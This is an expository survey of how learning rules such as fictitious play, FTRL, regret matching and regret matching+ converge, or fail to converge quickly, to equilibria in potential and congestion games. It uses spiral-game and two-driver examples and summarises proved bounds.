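|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 5, 6 | 11 | 27 |
| 5 | 5, 2 | 38 | 136 |
| 6 | 2, 2 | 174 | 816 |
| 7 | 2, 5 | 990 | 5,713 |
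| 8 | 4, 5 | 6,703 | 45,703 |
| 9 | 4, 3 | 52,406 | 411,328 |
| 10 | 3, 3 | 463,734 | 4,113,280 |
| 11 | 3, 4 | 4,577,014 | all later rounds |

Panageas and colleagues ran the version with four choices each, whose largest entry is 7, and the players reached it in round 990. With eight choices each, the equation gives about 100 billion rounds. For $n$ choices each and a start in the corner, they prove that the average strategies cannot form an ε-Nash equilibrium, for small enough ε, before round

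$$\Omega\!\left(4^n\bigl((\tfrac n2-2)!\bigr)^4+\frac{1}{n\sqrt\varepsilon}\right)$$

The symbol Ω means "at least a constant times". The first term bounds the time until the players first reach the top entry, and the second allows for the time their averages need to catch up. The bound holds for every way of breaking ties. If the first choices are uniformly random, play starts in the corner with probability $1/n^2$, so the expected time is at least this bound divided by $n^2$.

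The players do fairly well during most of this wait, each receiving 10 instead of 11 for the last 4.1 million rounds before equilibrium. In larger spirals the shortfall at the last stage is an even smaller share of the top payoff, so the result is about reaching an exact equilibrium and does not imply that players do badly on the way. They could avoid the delay by taking turns and responding only to each other's current choice, which would get them to 11 in ten moves.

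Fictitious play can also be slow in zero-sum games, although the known delays are milder. For every whole number $k\ge2$, *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs a zero-sum game in which the gap of the average strategies shrinks only as $t^{-1/k}$. Best responses in these games are unique after the first round, so tie-breaking does not cause the delay.

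### Why smoothing does not remove the delay

*(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that FTRL can need $2^{\Omega(m\log m)}$ rounds in a two-player potential game with $m$ choices each, even though it mixes its choices and so might be expected to discover the better entries early. The theorem covers every penalty that treats all choices alike, including entropy and the sum of squares. It allows steps of $t^{-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha \in [0, 1)$, so shrinking the steps at these rates does not avoid the bound. Payoffs in the game go up to $2m-1$, and the bound applies to any ε up to $1/(8m)$.

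The proof again follows the spiral. If a choice's total is worse than the leader's by $\gamma$, FTRL gives it a probability of at most $r/(\eta_t\gamma)$, where $r$ is the range of the penalty. For choices further along the spiral, $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $t$ while $1/\eta_t$ grows only as $t^\alpha$, so their probabilities stay close to zero. When the next choice takes the lead, the player mixes the old and new choices for order $t^\alpha$ rounds. The other player needs order $t$ rounds to close the gap in its own totals, so it cannot switch before its turn, and play passes through every stage in order.

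The starting point also matters here. FTRL normally starts with equal probabilities, from which it solves the original spiral within a constant number of rounds, because the rows and columns near the centre have the highest average payoffs. To prevent this, Anagnostides and colleagues added a row and a column with large negative payoffs, which make every choice except the first on the spiral look bad after one round.

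Multiplicative weights belongs to this family, so the bound applies to it too. Kleinberg and colleagues' convergence theorem still holds, but it does not guarantee that play reaches equilibrium in a practical amount of time.

Gradient descent avoids the problem by discarding part of the record. It uses the same squared distances as FTRL with the sum-of-squares penalty, but it starts each update from the current strategy. Suppose road A costs 1 less than road B for 100 rounds and 1 more afterwards, and $\eta=0.1$. Starting from one half, both rules choose A with certainty after ten rounds. When the costs reverse, gradient descent begins moving immediately and chooses B with certainty after 20 rounds. FTRL's cumulative costs still favor A by 100, so it chooses A with certainty for another 90 rounds and needs 110 rounds in all to move to B. In potential games, gradient descent reaches an ε-Nash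 equilibrium in a number of rounds polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

FTRL can therefore stall at a strategy that is far from a best response. Under gradient descent, a strategy that barely changes from round to round must be close to equilibrium, but this is not true of FTRL. Anagnostides and colleagues show, however, that if FTRL's strategies converge, they must converge to an equilibrium. In that case, each choice's average cost converges to its cost at the limit. Dividing FTRL's objective by $t$ gives these averages plus a penalty that vanishes as $t$ grows, so the limit must be a best response for every player.

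That argument does not rule out strategies that keep changing without converging. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization*, rule this out for finite potential games when time is continuous and the penalty is the sum of squares. They also construct a smooth objective that the same process improves forever without coming close to a stationary point, the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium. This objective cannot arise in a finite game, where the expected potential is a polynomial.

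### Many players and a path through a cube

With more players, fictitious play can be far slower still. Let each of $n$ players choose 0 or 1. The joint choices are the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, and each edge represents a switch by one player. Anagnostides and colleagues use a path called a "snake", in which each corner's only neighbors on the path are the corners just before and after it. All players receive the same payoff, which is the position of their joint choice on the path, or zero if it is off the path.

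One snake for three players runs through 000, 001, 011, 111 and 110, with payoffs rising from 1 to 5. At every corner before the last, exactly one player can gain by switching, and that player switches only once its record of past play favors the new choice. If players keep their current choice when tied, they reach the final corner in round 32. The third player switches from 0 to 1 and later back to 0. In the two-player spiral, players always switch to choices they have never used, so their records are easier to track.

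Fictitious play spends at least $(k-1)!$ rounds at the $k$-th corner, and there are snakes whose length is a constant fraction of $2^n$. It can therefore need $2^{\Omega(2^n)}$ rounds, doubly exponential in the number of players. Seven players have only 128 joint choices, but their longest snake has 50 moves, and fictitious play would need more than $10^{62}$ rounds to follow it. After rescaling so that the largest payoff is 1, the theorem applies to an ε of about $1/2^n$. It is an open question whether FTRL with small steps can be this slow, because players who mix are harder to keep on the path.

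### A falling potential and updates in turn

FTRL lowers the potential if its steps are small. At each update, the new strategy minimises the total cost so far plus the penalty, while the old strategy minimised the previous total plus the same penalty. Combining these two facts cancels the penalty and all earlier costs. At the latest costs, the new strategy therefore costs less than the old one by at least $\|\Delta_i\|^2/\eta$, where $\Delta_i$ is the change in player $i$'s strategy.

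If the players move together, their moves also affect one another's costs. Let $L$ measure how strongly costs respond to changes in the strategies, and let $\Delta$ combine all the players' changes. The expected potential then changes by

$$\Psi^{t+1}-\Psi^t\le-\Bigl(\frac1\eta-\frac L2\Bigr)\|\Delta\|^2$$

Anagnostides and colleagues require $\eta\le1/L$, which makes the fall at least $\|\Delta\|^2/(2\eta)$. For multiplicative weights in the two-driver game with halved costs, $L=\tfrac14$, so their condition is $\eta\le4$. The inequality itself rules out a rise for $\eta$ up to 8, exactly where the alternation between two states begins. If agents take turns, a constant step of any size is safe for the whole family, as it is for multiplicative weights.

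A falling potential does not limit how long FTRL takes to reach an approximate equilibrium, since FTRL can slow almost to a stop in the middle of the spiral. To obtain a time limit, Anagnostides and colleagues have players update in turn, and a player adopts the proposed strategy only if it would cut their current cost by at least $\varepsilon$. Then any no-regret rule reaches a $2\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium within $\exp(O(1/\varepsilon^2))$ rounds, where the constant depends on the game.

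The proof counts the updates and then the waits between them. Each update lowers the potential by at least ε, so there can be at most $D/\varepsilon$ of them, where $D$ is the potential's range. Between updates, every player's costs stay fixed. If play is not yet a $2\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, some player has a choice that is cheaper than its current strategy by more than $2\varepsilon$. As long as the rule's proposals improve on that strategy by less than ε, they build up regret of more than ε per round. Only credit from earlier rounds can offset this, and after $T$ rounds that credit is at most proportional to $T$. So if one update happens in round $T$, the next must come by round $T(1+P/\varepsilon)$, for some constant $P$. Multiplying these factors together gives

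$$\Bigl(1+\frac P\varepsilon\Bigr)^{D/\varepsilon}\le\exp\Bigl(\frac{PD}{\varepsilon^2}\Bigr)$$

The left side is smaller, of the form $\exp\bigl(O(\tfrac1\varepsilon\log\tfrac1\varepsilon)\bigr)$. With payoffs rescaled to at most 1, the spiral has about $1/\varepsilon$ stages, and each late stage is about $1/\varepsilon$ times as long as the one before. The slow case and the guarantee therefore have much the same structure. FTRL with updates in turn and a minimum gain still takes exponentially long on the spiral, so these conditions ensure that it reaches an equilibrium but not that it does so quickly.

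### Limits on every algorithm

No known algorithm quickly finds a pure equilibrium in every congestion game. In 2004 Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved that the general problem is PLS-complete. PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of problems that ask for a solution with no better neighbour, where a computer can quickly check a candidate and find a better neighbour if there is one. A fast algorithm for a PLS-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in PLS.

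*A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Giannakopoulos, 2023) notes a second consequence, that players who improve one at a time can take exponentially many moves to reach an equilibrium. This does not depend on any unproven assumption. Settling for an approximate equilibrium does not remove the difficulty in general, because Skopalik and Vöcking proved in 2008 that it is also PLS-complete to find a pure strategy profile from which no player can cut its cost by more than a given constant factor. Under mild restrictions on the game, however, *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for some constant factor.

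Allowing mixed equilibria makes the problem easier in theory, but probably not easy. In *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) prove that finding one is as hard as finding a point where gradient descent stops on a smooth function. Both problems are complete for CLS (continuous local search), which consists of the problems in both PLS and PPAD, a class based on fixed points of continuous functions. This hardness applies when the permitted error is exponentially small. If the error need only shrink polynomially with the size of the game, gradient descent is fast enough. The theorem is therefore compatible with the polynomial guarantees of Dadi, Panageas and colleagues for approximate equilibria, which may be mixed.

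These theorems concern games with a compact description. For example, 5,000 numbers specify the costs of 100 resources at every load from 1 to 50. If 50 players have two choices each, there are more than $10^{15}$ joint choices, too many to check one by one. A computer can simulate a learning rule, so a rule that was quick to compute in each round and always reached an exact pure equilibrium in polynomially many rounds would solve every problem in PLS in polynomial time.

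The spiral game is easy to solve by comparison, because its description lists every joint choice. With eight choices per player, a computer can solve it by finding the largest of 64 entries, while fictitious play needs about 100 billion rounds. The seven-player snake takes 128 checks. These delays come from the learning rules, which give old rounds the same weight as new ones, and not from computational hardness.

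### Typical games

A worst-case bound shows that fictitious play is slow in some games, but not how common those games are. *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Swenson and Kar, 2017) proves that the continuous-time version converges exponentially fast in almost every potential game from almost every starting point. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because continuous time in that model corresponds to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Exponential convergence therefore becomes a rate of about $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, with a constant that depends on the game and the starting point. The spiral's 4.6 million rounds correspond to only about 15 units of continuous time.

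In the spiral, fictitious play reaches the equilibrium in round 5,610 if the players start at the entry 6, about 800 times sooner than if they start at the entry 1.

Random noise removes some kinds of slow convergence. Giannakopoulos adds independent noise to the cost of every resource at every load. Players then move one at a time, and only if the move cuts their cost by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. With $n$ players and $m$ resources, the expected number of moves is at most about $\phi n^2m^3/\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\phi$ is larger when the noise is more concentrated. Giannakopoulos concludes that the hard cases for this process are "fragile".

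The spiral is more robust to changes in its entries under fictitious play. If every entry changed by up to 0.05, unused choices would still fall behind in proportion to time, and the next choice on the path would still gain only about 1 per round, so the run from the corner would still take more than a million rounds.

Long spirals are unlikely to arise by chance, however. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) defines a random potential game as one in which the potential of each joint choice is drawn independently from the same distribution. Suppose two players, each with many choices, take turns playing best responses in such a game. After the first move, the current entry in the table of potentials is the largest in its column, and the chance that it is also the largest in its row is about ½. If it is not, the next move reaches an entry larger than all the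 others in that row and the earlier column, which has about a ⅔ chance of also being the largest in its own column, and so on. The probability that play needs at least ten moves is therefore about $1/10!$, or one in 3.6 million.

Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, study games where the two players get the same payoff with probability $p$ at each joint choice, and independent payoffs otherwise. For any positive $p$, however small, best responses reach a pure equilibrium with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of available choices grows. Players in this model respond only to the latest choices. Fictitious play and FTRL also count every earlier round, so they may take a different path through the same game.

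## Regret matching and regret matching+

Fictitious play and FTRL are slow on the spiral because they keep penalizing choices for poor results in early rounds, even after those choices have become better. Regret matching has the same weakness. Regret matching+ removes it by changing one line of the rule, and players who use it reach an approximate equilibrium in a number of rounds polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

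*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) introduced regret matching. In the paper's main version, a player switches from its current choice to each alternative with probability proportional to its regret for not having used that alternative, and the empirical distribution of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria. Most later work uses a simpler version that ignores the current choice and guarantees convergence only to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Oskari Tammelin proposed regret matching+ in 2014, and it became central to the strongest poker programs.

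### The two rules

Each player keeps one number $r_k$ for every choice $k$, usually starting at zero, and begins with any strategy $p$. In each round it does the following:

1. If at least one $r_k$ is positive, play each choice with probability proportional to $\max(r_k,0)$. Otherwise repeat the previous strategy.
2. Observe the cost $c_k$ of every choice and compute the expected cost of the strategy just used, $\hat c=\sum_kp_kc_k$.
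3. Update the regrets. Regret matching sets $r_k\leftarrow r_k+\hat c-c_k$. Regret matching+ sets $r_k\leftarrow\max(r_k+\hat c-c_k,\,0)$.

Neither rule requires choosing a step size. Multiplying all costs by ten also multiplies all regrets by ten, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. One round's costs shift the probabilities less when the sum of the positive regrets is large, so this sum controls how far the probabilities move, as a step size would.

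### Two drivers by hand

In the original two-driver game, a driver's cost is 1 alone on a road and 2 when sharing it. Suppose each driver sees the expected costs of both roads, and both start on A. Each has a cost of 2 and would have had a cost of 1 on B, so each has a regret of 1 for B and 0 for A, and both move to B in round 2. Now A would have cost 1 less, so the regret for A also rises to 1. From round 3, both drivers take each road with probability one half. The roads then have equal expected costs, so the regrets stop changing and the drivers never leave the mixed equilibrium. Regret matching and regret matching+ behave identically here because no regret becomes negative.

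If the drivers instead updated on their actual choices, they would have an even chance of separating in round 3. The driver on A would then have regrets of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the other driver would have the reverse, so both would stay where they were.

The next table shows each driver's probability of taking A, with expected costs and simultaneous updates.

| Round | Regret matching, both from 0.60 | Regret matching, driver 1 from 0.60 | Regret matching, driver 2 from 0.59 | Regret matching+, driver 1 from 0.60 | Regret matching+, driver 2 from 0.59 |
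|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.590 | 0.600 | 0.590 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.885 | 0.896 | 0.886 | 0.903 | 0.894 |
| 4 | 0.509 | 0.515 | 0.503 | 0.530 | 0.522 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.540 | 0.460 | 0.524 | 0.478 |
| 12 | 0.500 | 0.808 | 0.192 | 0.646 | 0.355 |
| 15 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under regret matching+ too, drivers who start out identical stay identical and end at the saddle. Drivers who start slightly apart overshoot together at first, because their regrets are still small. Once their probabilities are near one half, each round multiplies the difference between them by about $1+1/S$, where $S$ is the sum of a driver's regrets. Here $S$ is about 1.7, so the difference grows by about 60% per round until the drivers separate.

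The drivers separate faster if they take turns updating. If both start at 0.6 and driver 1 updates first, driver 1 puts probability 1 on B, and driver 2 responds by putting probability 1 on A. But if both start at 0.5, neither has any regret, so their strategies never change.

The two rules update regret differently after the drivers separate. Driver 1 is on A, and its delay would be 1 higher on B, so its regret for B falls by 1 in every round under regret matching but stays at zero under regret matching+. If driver 2 moves to A permanently after 100 rounds, driver 1 stays on the crowded road for about another 100 rounds under regret matching, while its regret for B climbs back to zero. Under regret matching+, it begins to move after one round and is certain to take B after four.

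### Two decades without a proof

Low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, so a proof of convergence to a Nash equilibrium had to use a property specific to regret matching. The method for multiplicative weights makes the step size small enough that the potential decreases, but this can't be done for regret matching because it has no step size parameter.

Hart and Mas-Colell gave early partial results in *Regret-Based Continuous-Time Dynamics* (2003). They proved that in two-player potential games, the average joint play of a continuous-time version of regret matching converges to the set of Nash equilibria. They also gave a proof in discrete time, but for a variant that Anagnostides and colleagues call somewhat artificial.

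*No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives a shorter way to prove results of this kind. A choice with positive regret would have had a lower average cost against the opponent's past play than the player's actual average cost. That actual cost exceeds the average cost of the best fixed choice by at most the player's largest average regret. A player who uses only choices with positive regret is therefore nearly best-responding to the opponent's past play, with an error that vanishes over time. This makes regret matching closely related to fictitious play, whose average strategies converge in potential games.

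Marden (2007), in *Learning in Large-Scale Games and Cooperative Control*, presents joint work with Gürdal Arslan and Jeff Shamma that changed the rule to obtain a proof. Their players have a fading memory, so each round replaces the old regret $r_k$ with $(1-\rho)r_k+\rho(\hat c-c_k)$, where $\hat c$ is the cost of the actual choice. They also have inertia, which means that each player repeats its last choice with some fixed probability regardless of regret. Play then converges with probability 1 to a pure Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers every congestion game in which no player is ever indifferent between two choices. (The earlier game with three drivers on two identical roads fails this test.)

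In the proof, inertia gives all players a positive chance of repeating the same joint choice for many rounds. Because memory fades, their regrets then depend almost entirely on that joint choice. If it is not an equilibrium, there is a positive chance that exactly one player switches and lowers its cost by doing so. A chain of such events leads to a pure equilibrium, where every alternative has negative regret and play stops changing. The chance of completing the chain within a fixed number of rounds is at least some positive constant, whichever round it starts from, so play eventually reaches an equilibrium. However, this constant can be tiny, and Marden notes that the proof for a closely related rule suggests a convergence time exponential in the size of the game.

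Simulations converged much faster. Marden simulated 100 drivers on five parallel roads with random linear costs, using a memory parameter of $\rho=0.1$ and a 15% chance that a driver would repeat the last choice. The loads fluctuated at first but settled within 250 rounds, with nearly equal costs on all five roads. Marden expected similar results without fading memory or inertia, but wrote that the proofs had been "elusive".

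### How regret matching+ lowers the potential

In their 2025 work on regret matching, Anagnostides and colleagues gave the first proof for regret matching+ itself. Suppose a player could lower its cost by $g$ with a best response. They show that one update lowers its expected cost, at the costs it has just seen, by at least

$$\frac{g^2}{\sum_kr_k'}$$

where $r_k'$ are the regrets after the update. Driver 1's first move in the two-driver game meets this bound exactly. When both drivers are on A, its gap is 1, its new regrets sum to 1, and its cost falls by 1.

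When players take turns, the mover's saving is also the fall in the potential. Scale the costs so that a player's choices never differ by more than 1, and let $m$ be the largest number of choices any player has. With zero starting regrets, a player's regrets after $t$ rounds sum to at most $m\sqrt t$. As long as some player's gap exceeds $\varepsilon$, the potential therefore falls by at least $\varepsilon^2/(m\sqrt t)$ in round $t$. Over $T$ rounds these falls add up to at least $\varepsilon^2\sqrt T/m$, which cannot exceed the range $D$ of the potential, so

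$$T\le\frac{(mD)^2}{\varepsilon^4}$$

This bound is for a "lazy" version, in which a player updates only when its gap exceeds $\varepsilon$. A similar bound, also of order $1/\varepsilon^4$, holds when all players update in turn, whatever their gaps. The second bound is a best-iterate guarantee, meaning that at least one round within that time is good.

The bound on $T$ in this proof depends on how slowly regrets grow, although low regret alone does not imply a Nash equilibrium. If regrets grew in proportion to $t$, the guaranteed falls would shrink as $1/t$ and their sum would grow only as $\log T$, so the bound would be exponential. If regrets stayed bounded, the bound would improve to order $1/\varepsilon^2$. One way to keep them bounded is to multiply them by $1-\gamma$ in every round. This is again a form of fading memory, but now with a convergence rate, since the lazy alternating version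 needs at most about $mD/(\varepsilon^2\sqrt\gamma)$ rounds.

When players update simultaneously, small regrets are a problem because they allow large jumps, like those in rounds 2 and 3 of the table, and the others' jumps can cancel a player's saving. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the potential falls in every round once the regrets are large enough, and that the sum of a player's squared regrets rises in every round by at least the square of that player's gap. Unless the gaps are small, the regrets soon grow, so players cannot keep jumping forever with small regrets.

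The guarantee for simultaneous play depends on the starting regrets. If each player starts with the same large regret for all its choices, set according to $m$ and how strongly costs respond to strategies, the bound is of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. From zero regrets, the proved bound is of order $1/\varepsilon^8$ and applies to the lazy version. The $1/\varepsilon^4$ rate also holds in symmetric games if all players start with the same strategy, because they then act like a single player minimising the potential over shared strategies.

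In the two-driver game, both faster guarantees lead to the saddle. If each driver's starting regrets are equal, both drivers start at one half and stay there. If the drivers instead share a strategy other than one half, they move to one half, as in the second column of the table.

### Why plain regret matching can take exponentially long

The inequality above can fail for plain regret matching because a choice with negative regret gets no probability, even when it has become the best choice. Anagnostides and colleagues use the spiral game to show how long this can last.

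When play reaches entry $k$, the choice that would raise the payoff to $k+1$ would have earned nothing in any earlier round, so its regret is minus the player's total payoff before reaching $k$. That regret rises by only 1 per round, so play stays at $k$ about $k$ times as long as it stayed at the previous entry, as under fictitious play. With six choices each and a start in the corner, the players again need several million rounds.

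The formal proof also covers rounds in which a player mixes two choices, and shows that play stays around entry $k$ for at least $(k-2)!/2^{k-3}$ rounds. In a spiral with ten rows and columns, that means more than 638 million rounds at the entry just before the highest. In general, regret matching needs $m^{\Omega(m)}$ rounds to reach a $\frac1{2m}$-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with a common payoff and $m$ choices each. The bound still holds if the players take turns. It also holds if they start from uniform probabilities and update simultaneously, provided the game has extra choices that steer play into the corner.

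The empirical distribution of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. A player would have earned very little by always using the neglected choice, and so has no regret about ignoring it.

Regret matching+ resets the neglected choice's regret to zero whenever it would be negative, so the choice gains probability as soon as it becomes better than the current strategy. When players take turns, starting from the same corner of the six-choice spiral, regret matching+ reaches the top entry in 38 rounds.

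The difference resembles that between FTRL and gradient descent in the previous section. Gabriele Farina and others showed in 2021 that regret matching is a form of FTRL in a larger space of strategies, and that regret matching+ is a form of mirror descent in the same space. The lower bound concerns only speed. It is still unknown, even when players take turns, whether plain regret matching eventually converges in every potential game.

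### Regret that stays bounded

Anagnostides and colleagues also asked whether the regret of regret matching+ can really grow as $\sqrt T$ in a potential game. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization*, prove that it cannot when players take turns. Let $r$ and $r'$ be a player's regrets before and after an update, and let $h$ be the amount by which the update lowers its expected cost at the costs it has just seen. Then

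$$2h\sum_kr_k'=\|r'\|^2-\|r\|^2+\|r'-r\|^2$$

where $\|r\|^2$ is the sum of the squared regrets. To see why, note that wherever $r_k'$ is positive, the rule has added exactly $\hat c-c_k$ to the regret. The saving $h$ is the average of $\hat c-c_k$ under the new probabilities, which are proportional to $r_k'$. So $h\sum_kr_k'=\sum_kr_k'(r_k'-r_k)$, and expanding the squares gives the identity. In driver 1's first move from A to B, the regrets go from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and $h=1$, so both sides equal 2.

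The earlier analysis used only the last term, which measures how far the regrets moved. The other two terms show that regrets can grow in size only if the player also saves. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana turn this into the bound $\|r'\|-\|r\|\le\sqrt{m-1}\,h$, and show that no smaller constant would do. When players take turns, every saving lowers the potential by the same amount, so all savings together total at most $D$. A player who starts with zero regrets therefore never has regret above $\sqrt{m-1}\,D$, however long the game lasts. In the two-driver game this limit is 1. (The regret compares costs at the moments when the player updates.)

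Bounded regrets improve the lazy guarantee to

$$1+\frac{\sqrt{m(m-1)}\,D^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds from zero regrets. For the two drivers and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the guaranteed time falls from 400 million rounds to about 14,000. Both figures are worst-case bounds, and drivers who both start at 0.6 need one round. To avoid fixing $\varepsilon$ in advance, players can halve the threshold whenever a full round passes without an update.

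If every player updates in every round, the time is again of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, but the constant includes a factor of $1/\delta^2$. When regrets start at zero, $\delta$ is the smallest size of any player's first positive regrets or 1, whichever is smaller. The bound depends on $\delta$ because a tiny change in tiny regrets can change the probabilities completely. Suppose driver 1 starts at 0.5 and driver 2 at 0.501. Driver 1's first positive regret is then 0.001, which multiplies the bound by a million, yet the drivers separate as soon as each has updated once. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana also prove that the gap at the end of each round tends to zero under this version, so play does not drift away from equilibrium after a round with a small gap.

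The order of the proved bounds for regret matching+ in potential games is as follows.

| Updates | Starting regrets | Anagnostides and colleagues | Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, only if the gap exceeds ε | Any | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| In turn, everyone | Zero | $1/\varepsilon^4$, constant depends on $\delta$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$, constant depends on $\delta$ |
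| Simultaneous, symmetric game, identical starts | Zero | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Simultaneous, any potential game | Large and equal | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | No new bound |
| Simultaneous, only if the gap exceeds ε | Zero | $1/\varepsilon^8$ | No new bound |

The new argument does not extend to simultaneous play in general because when players move together, as when both drivers switch roads at once, their savings no longer add up to the fall in the potential. Whether regret can grow without limit in such cases is an open question.

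All the bounds in the table concern approximate equilibria, which may be mixed. Two drivers who each start by choosing either road with probability one half satisfy all of them, yet choose the same road half the time. Among the results described here for regret-based rules, only the one for the rule with inertia and fading memory guarantees a pure equilibrium, and it gives no practical time limit. The fast guarantees also require players to know the cost of every choice, including those they did not make. Both Anagnostides and colleagues and Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana leave open whether regret matching+ keeps its guarantees when costs are noisy or players see only the cost of the choice they made.

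## Learning from one's own costs alone

Exponential weights and gradient descent can reach equilibria even when players see only the costs of their own choices, if the players keep trying choices that look bad. This exploration makes learning noisier and slower.

### Why players must explore

A driver who sees only its own costs cannot notice when a road it has stopped using improves. Suppose driver 1 tries each road once, then always picks the one with the lower average cost so far. On day 1 it takes A alone, at a cost of 1. On day 2 it shares B with driver 2, at a cost of 2. Driver 2 then moves to A for good, and driver 1 returns to A on day 3. Driver 1's average cost on A climbs towards 2 but never reaches it, while its average on B stays at 2. Driver 1 therefore shares A forever, although B is empty and would cost 1. With full feedback, where driver 1 also learns what the other road would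 have cost each day, B would have the lower average after day 5.

Players who see only their own costs therefore have to estimate the rest. The standard method divides each observed cost by the probability of observing it. If a player makes choice $k$ with probability $p_k$ and its cost is $c_k$, the estimate is

$$\hat c_k=\begin{cases}c_k/p_k&\text{if the player chose }k\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

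Its average is $p_k\cdot c_k/p_k=c_k$, so the estimate is unbiased. Its variance is $c_k^2(1/p_k-1)$, which grows without limit as $p_k$ shrinks.

Suppose driver 1 takes B with probability 0.05 and driver 2 always takes B, so for driver 1, B costs 2 and A costs 1. The estimate for B is 2/0.05 = 40 when driver 1 takes B, which happens in one round out of twenty on average, and zero otherwise. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is about 8.7. Under exponential weights with a step size of 0.1, full feedback would lower the log-odds of B by 0.1 in every round. With estimates, the log-odds fall by 4 when driver 1 takes B and rise by about 0.105 when driver 1 takes A. The average change is still −0.1, but a single trip on B cuts its probability from 5% to about 0.1%. If driver 1 took B again next, the estimate would be about 2,000.

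A minimum probability for every choice prevents such extremes. For example, a player can choose uniformly at random with probability $\mu$ and follow exponential weights otherwise. With two roads and $\mu=0.1$, no road's probability falls below 0.05, and no estimate exceeds 40. But players keep exploring after they have found an equilibrium. Two drivers who have settled on different roads would still choose the same road in 9.5% of rounds, for an average cost of 1.095 instead of 1. To reach an exact equilibrium, players must reduce $\mu$ over time, but slowly enough to keep the estimates from growing too large.

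### Exponential weights in potential games

*Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games* (Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos, 2017) studies this rule in generic potential games, where small changes to the payoffs neither create nor destroy equilibria. The paper uses payoffs, but the same conditions apply to costs. It proves that with a constant $\mu>0$ and step sizes of $t^{-\beta}$, where $0<\beta\le 1$, the players' strategies converge with probability 1 to an approximate equilibrium, and that the approximation error goes to zero as $\mu$ does. The game with three drivers on two identical roads is not generic, because it has a continuum of equilibria.

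Because the estimates are correct on average, play again follows the replicator equation when the steps are small, now with exploration included. A separate argument about the random errors rules out convergence to a point where some player neglects a lower-cost choice.

For convergence to an exact equilibrium, Cohen and colleagues let $\mu_t$ shrink to zero. They use $\beta$ above ½ and require of the step sizes $\eta_t$ that

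$$\frac{\eta_t}{\mu_t^2}\to0,\qquad\sum_t\frac{\eta_t^2}{\mu_t}<\infty,\qquad\frac{\mu_t-\mu_{t+1}}{\eta_t^2}\to0$$

The first two conditions keep exploration high enough for the noise to average out, and the third makes exploration change slowly. No schedule can satisfy all the conditions as printed. The third implies that the relative decrease $(\mu_t-\mu_{t+1})/\mu_t$ eventually stays below $\eta_t^2/\mu_t$, and the second implies that the terms $\eta_t^2/\mu_t$ have a finite sum. A positive sequence whose relative decreases have a finite sum cannot shrink to zero. Replacing $\eta_t^2$ with $\eta_t$ in the third condition would remove the contradiction, and seems closer to what the comparison with the replicator equation requires. Step sizes of $t^{-0.8}$ and exploration of $t^{-0.3}$ would then satisfy all the conditions. This problem does not affect the theorem for constant exploration.

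Cohen and colleagues also prove that if play converges to a pure equilibrium and $\mu$ is constant, it converges quickly once it is close. The probability of any other choice, beyond what exploration requires, falls roughly as $e^{-ct^{1-\beta}}$ for some constant $c>0$. This result does not bound the time play takes to get close. In the spiral game, exponential weights can take exponentially long to do so, even when players see every cost.

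### Strict equilibria survive noise

Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) prove in *Survival of the strictest* that, in all finite games and for a broad class of FTRL rules, an equilibrium is stochastically asymptotically stable exactly when it is strict. An equilibrium is strict if every player who deviates alone ends up strictly worse off, so a strict equilibrium is always pure. An equilibrium is stochastically asymptotically stable if noisy learners who start close enough to it stay close and converge to it, with a probability as near to 1 as desired.

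For players who see only their own payoffs, the theorem requires small enough steps with

$$\sum_t\eta_t=\infty,\qquad\sum_t\eta_t\mu_t<\infty,\qquad\sum_t\frac{\eta_t^2}{\mu_t}<\infty$$

Steps of $t^{-0.7}$ with exploration of $t^{-0.35}$ satisfy all three.

Suppose the drivers are near a strict equilibrium, with driver 1 almost certain to take A and driver 2 almost certain to take B. Road A then costs driver 1 about 1 less than B, so each update under exponential weights raises driver 1's log-odds of taking A by about $\eta_t$ on average. The first condition makes these increases add up without limit. The second limits the accumulated bias from exploration, and the third limits the accumulated random error. With high probability, these errors never outweigh the advantage of A. The probability is below 1 because a run of unlucky estimates can always move the drivers away from the equilibrium.

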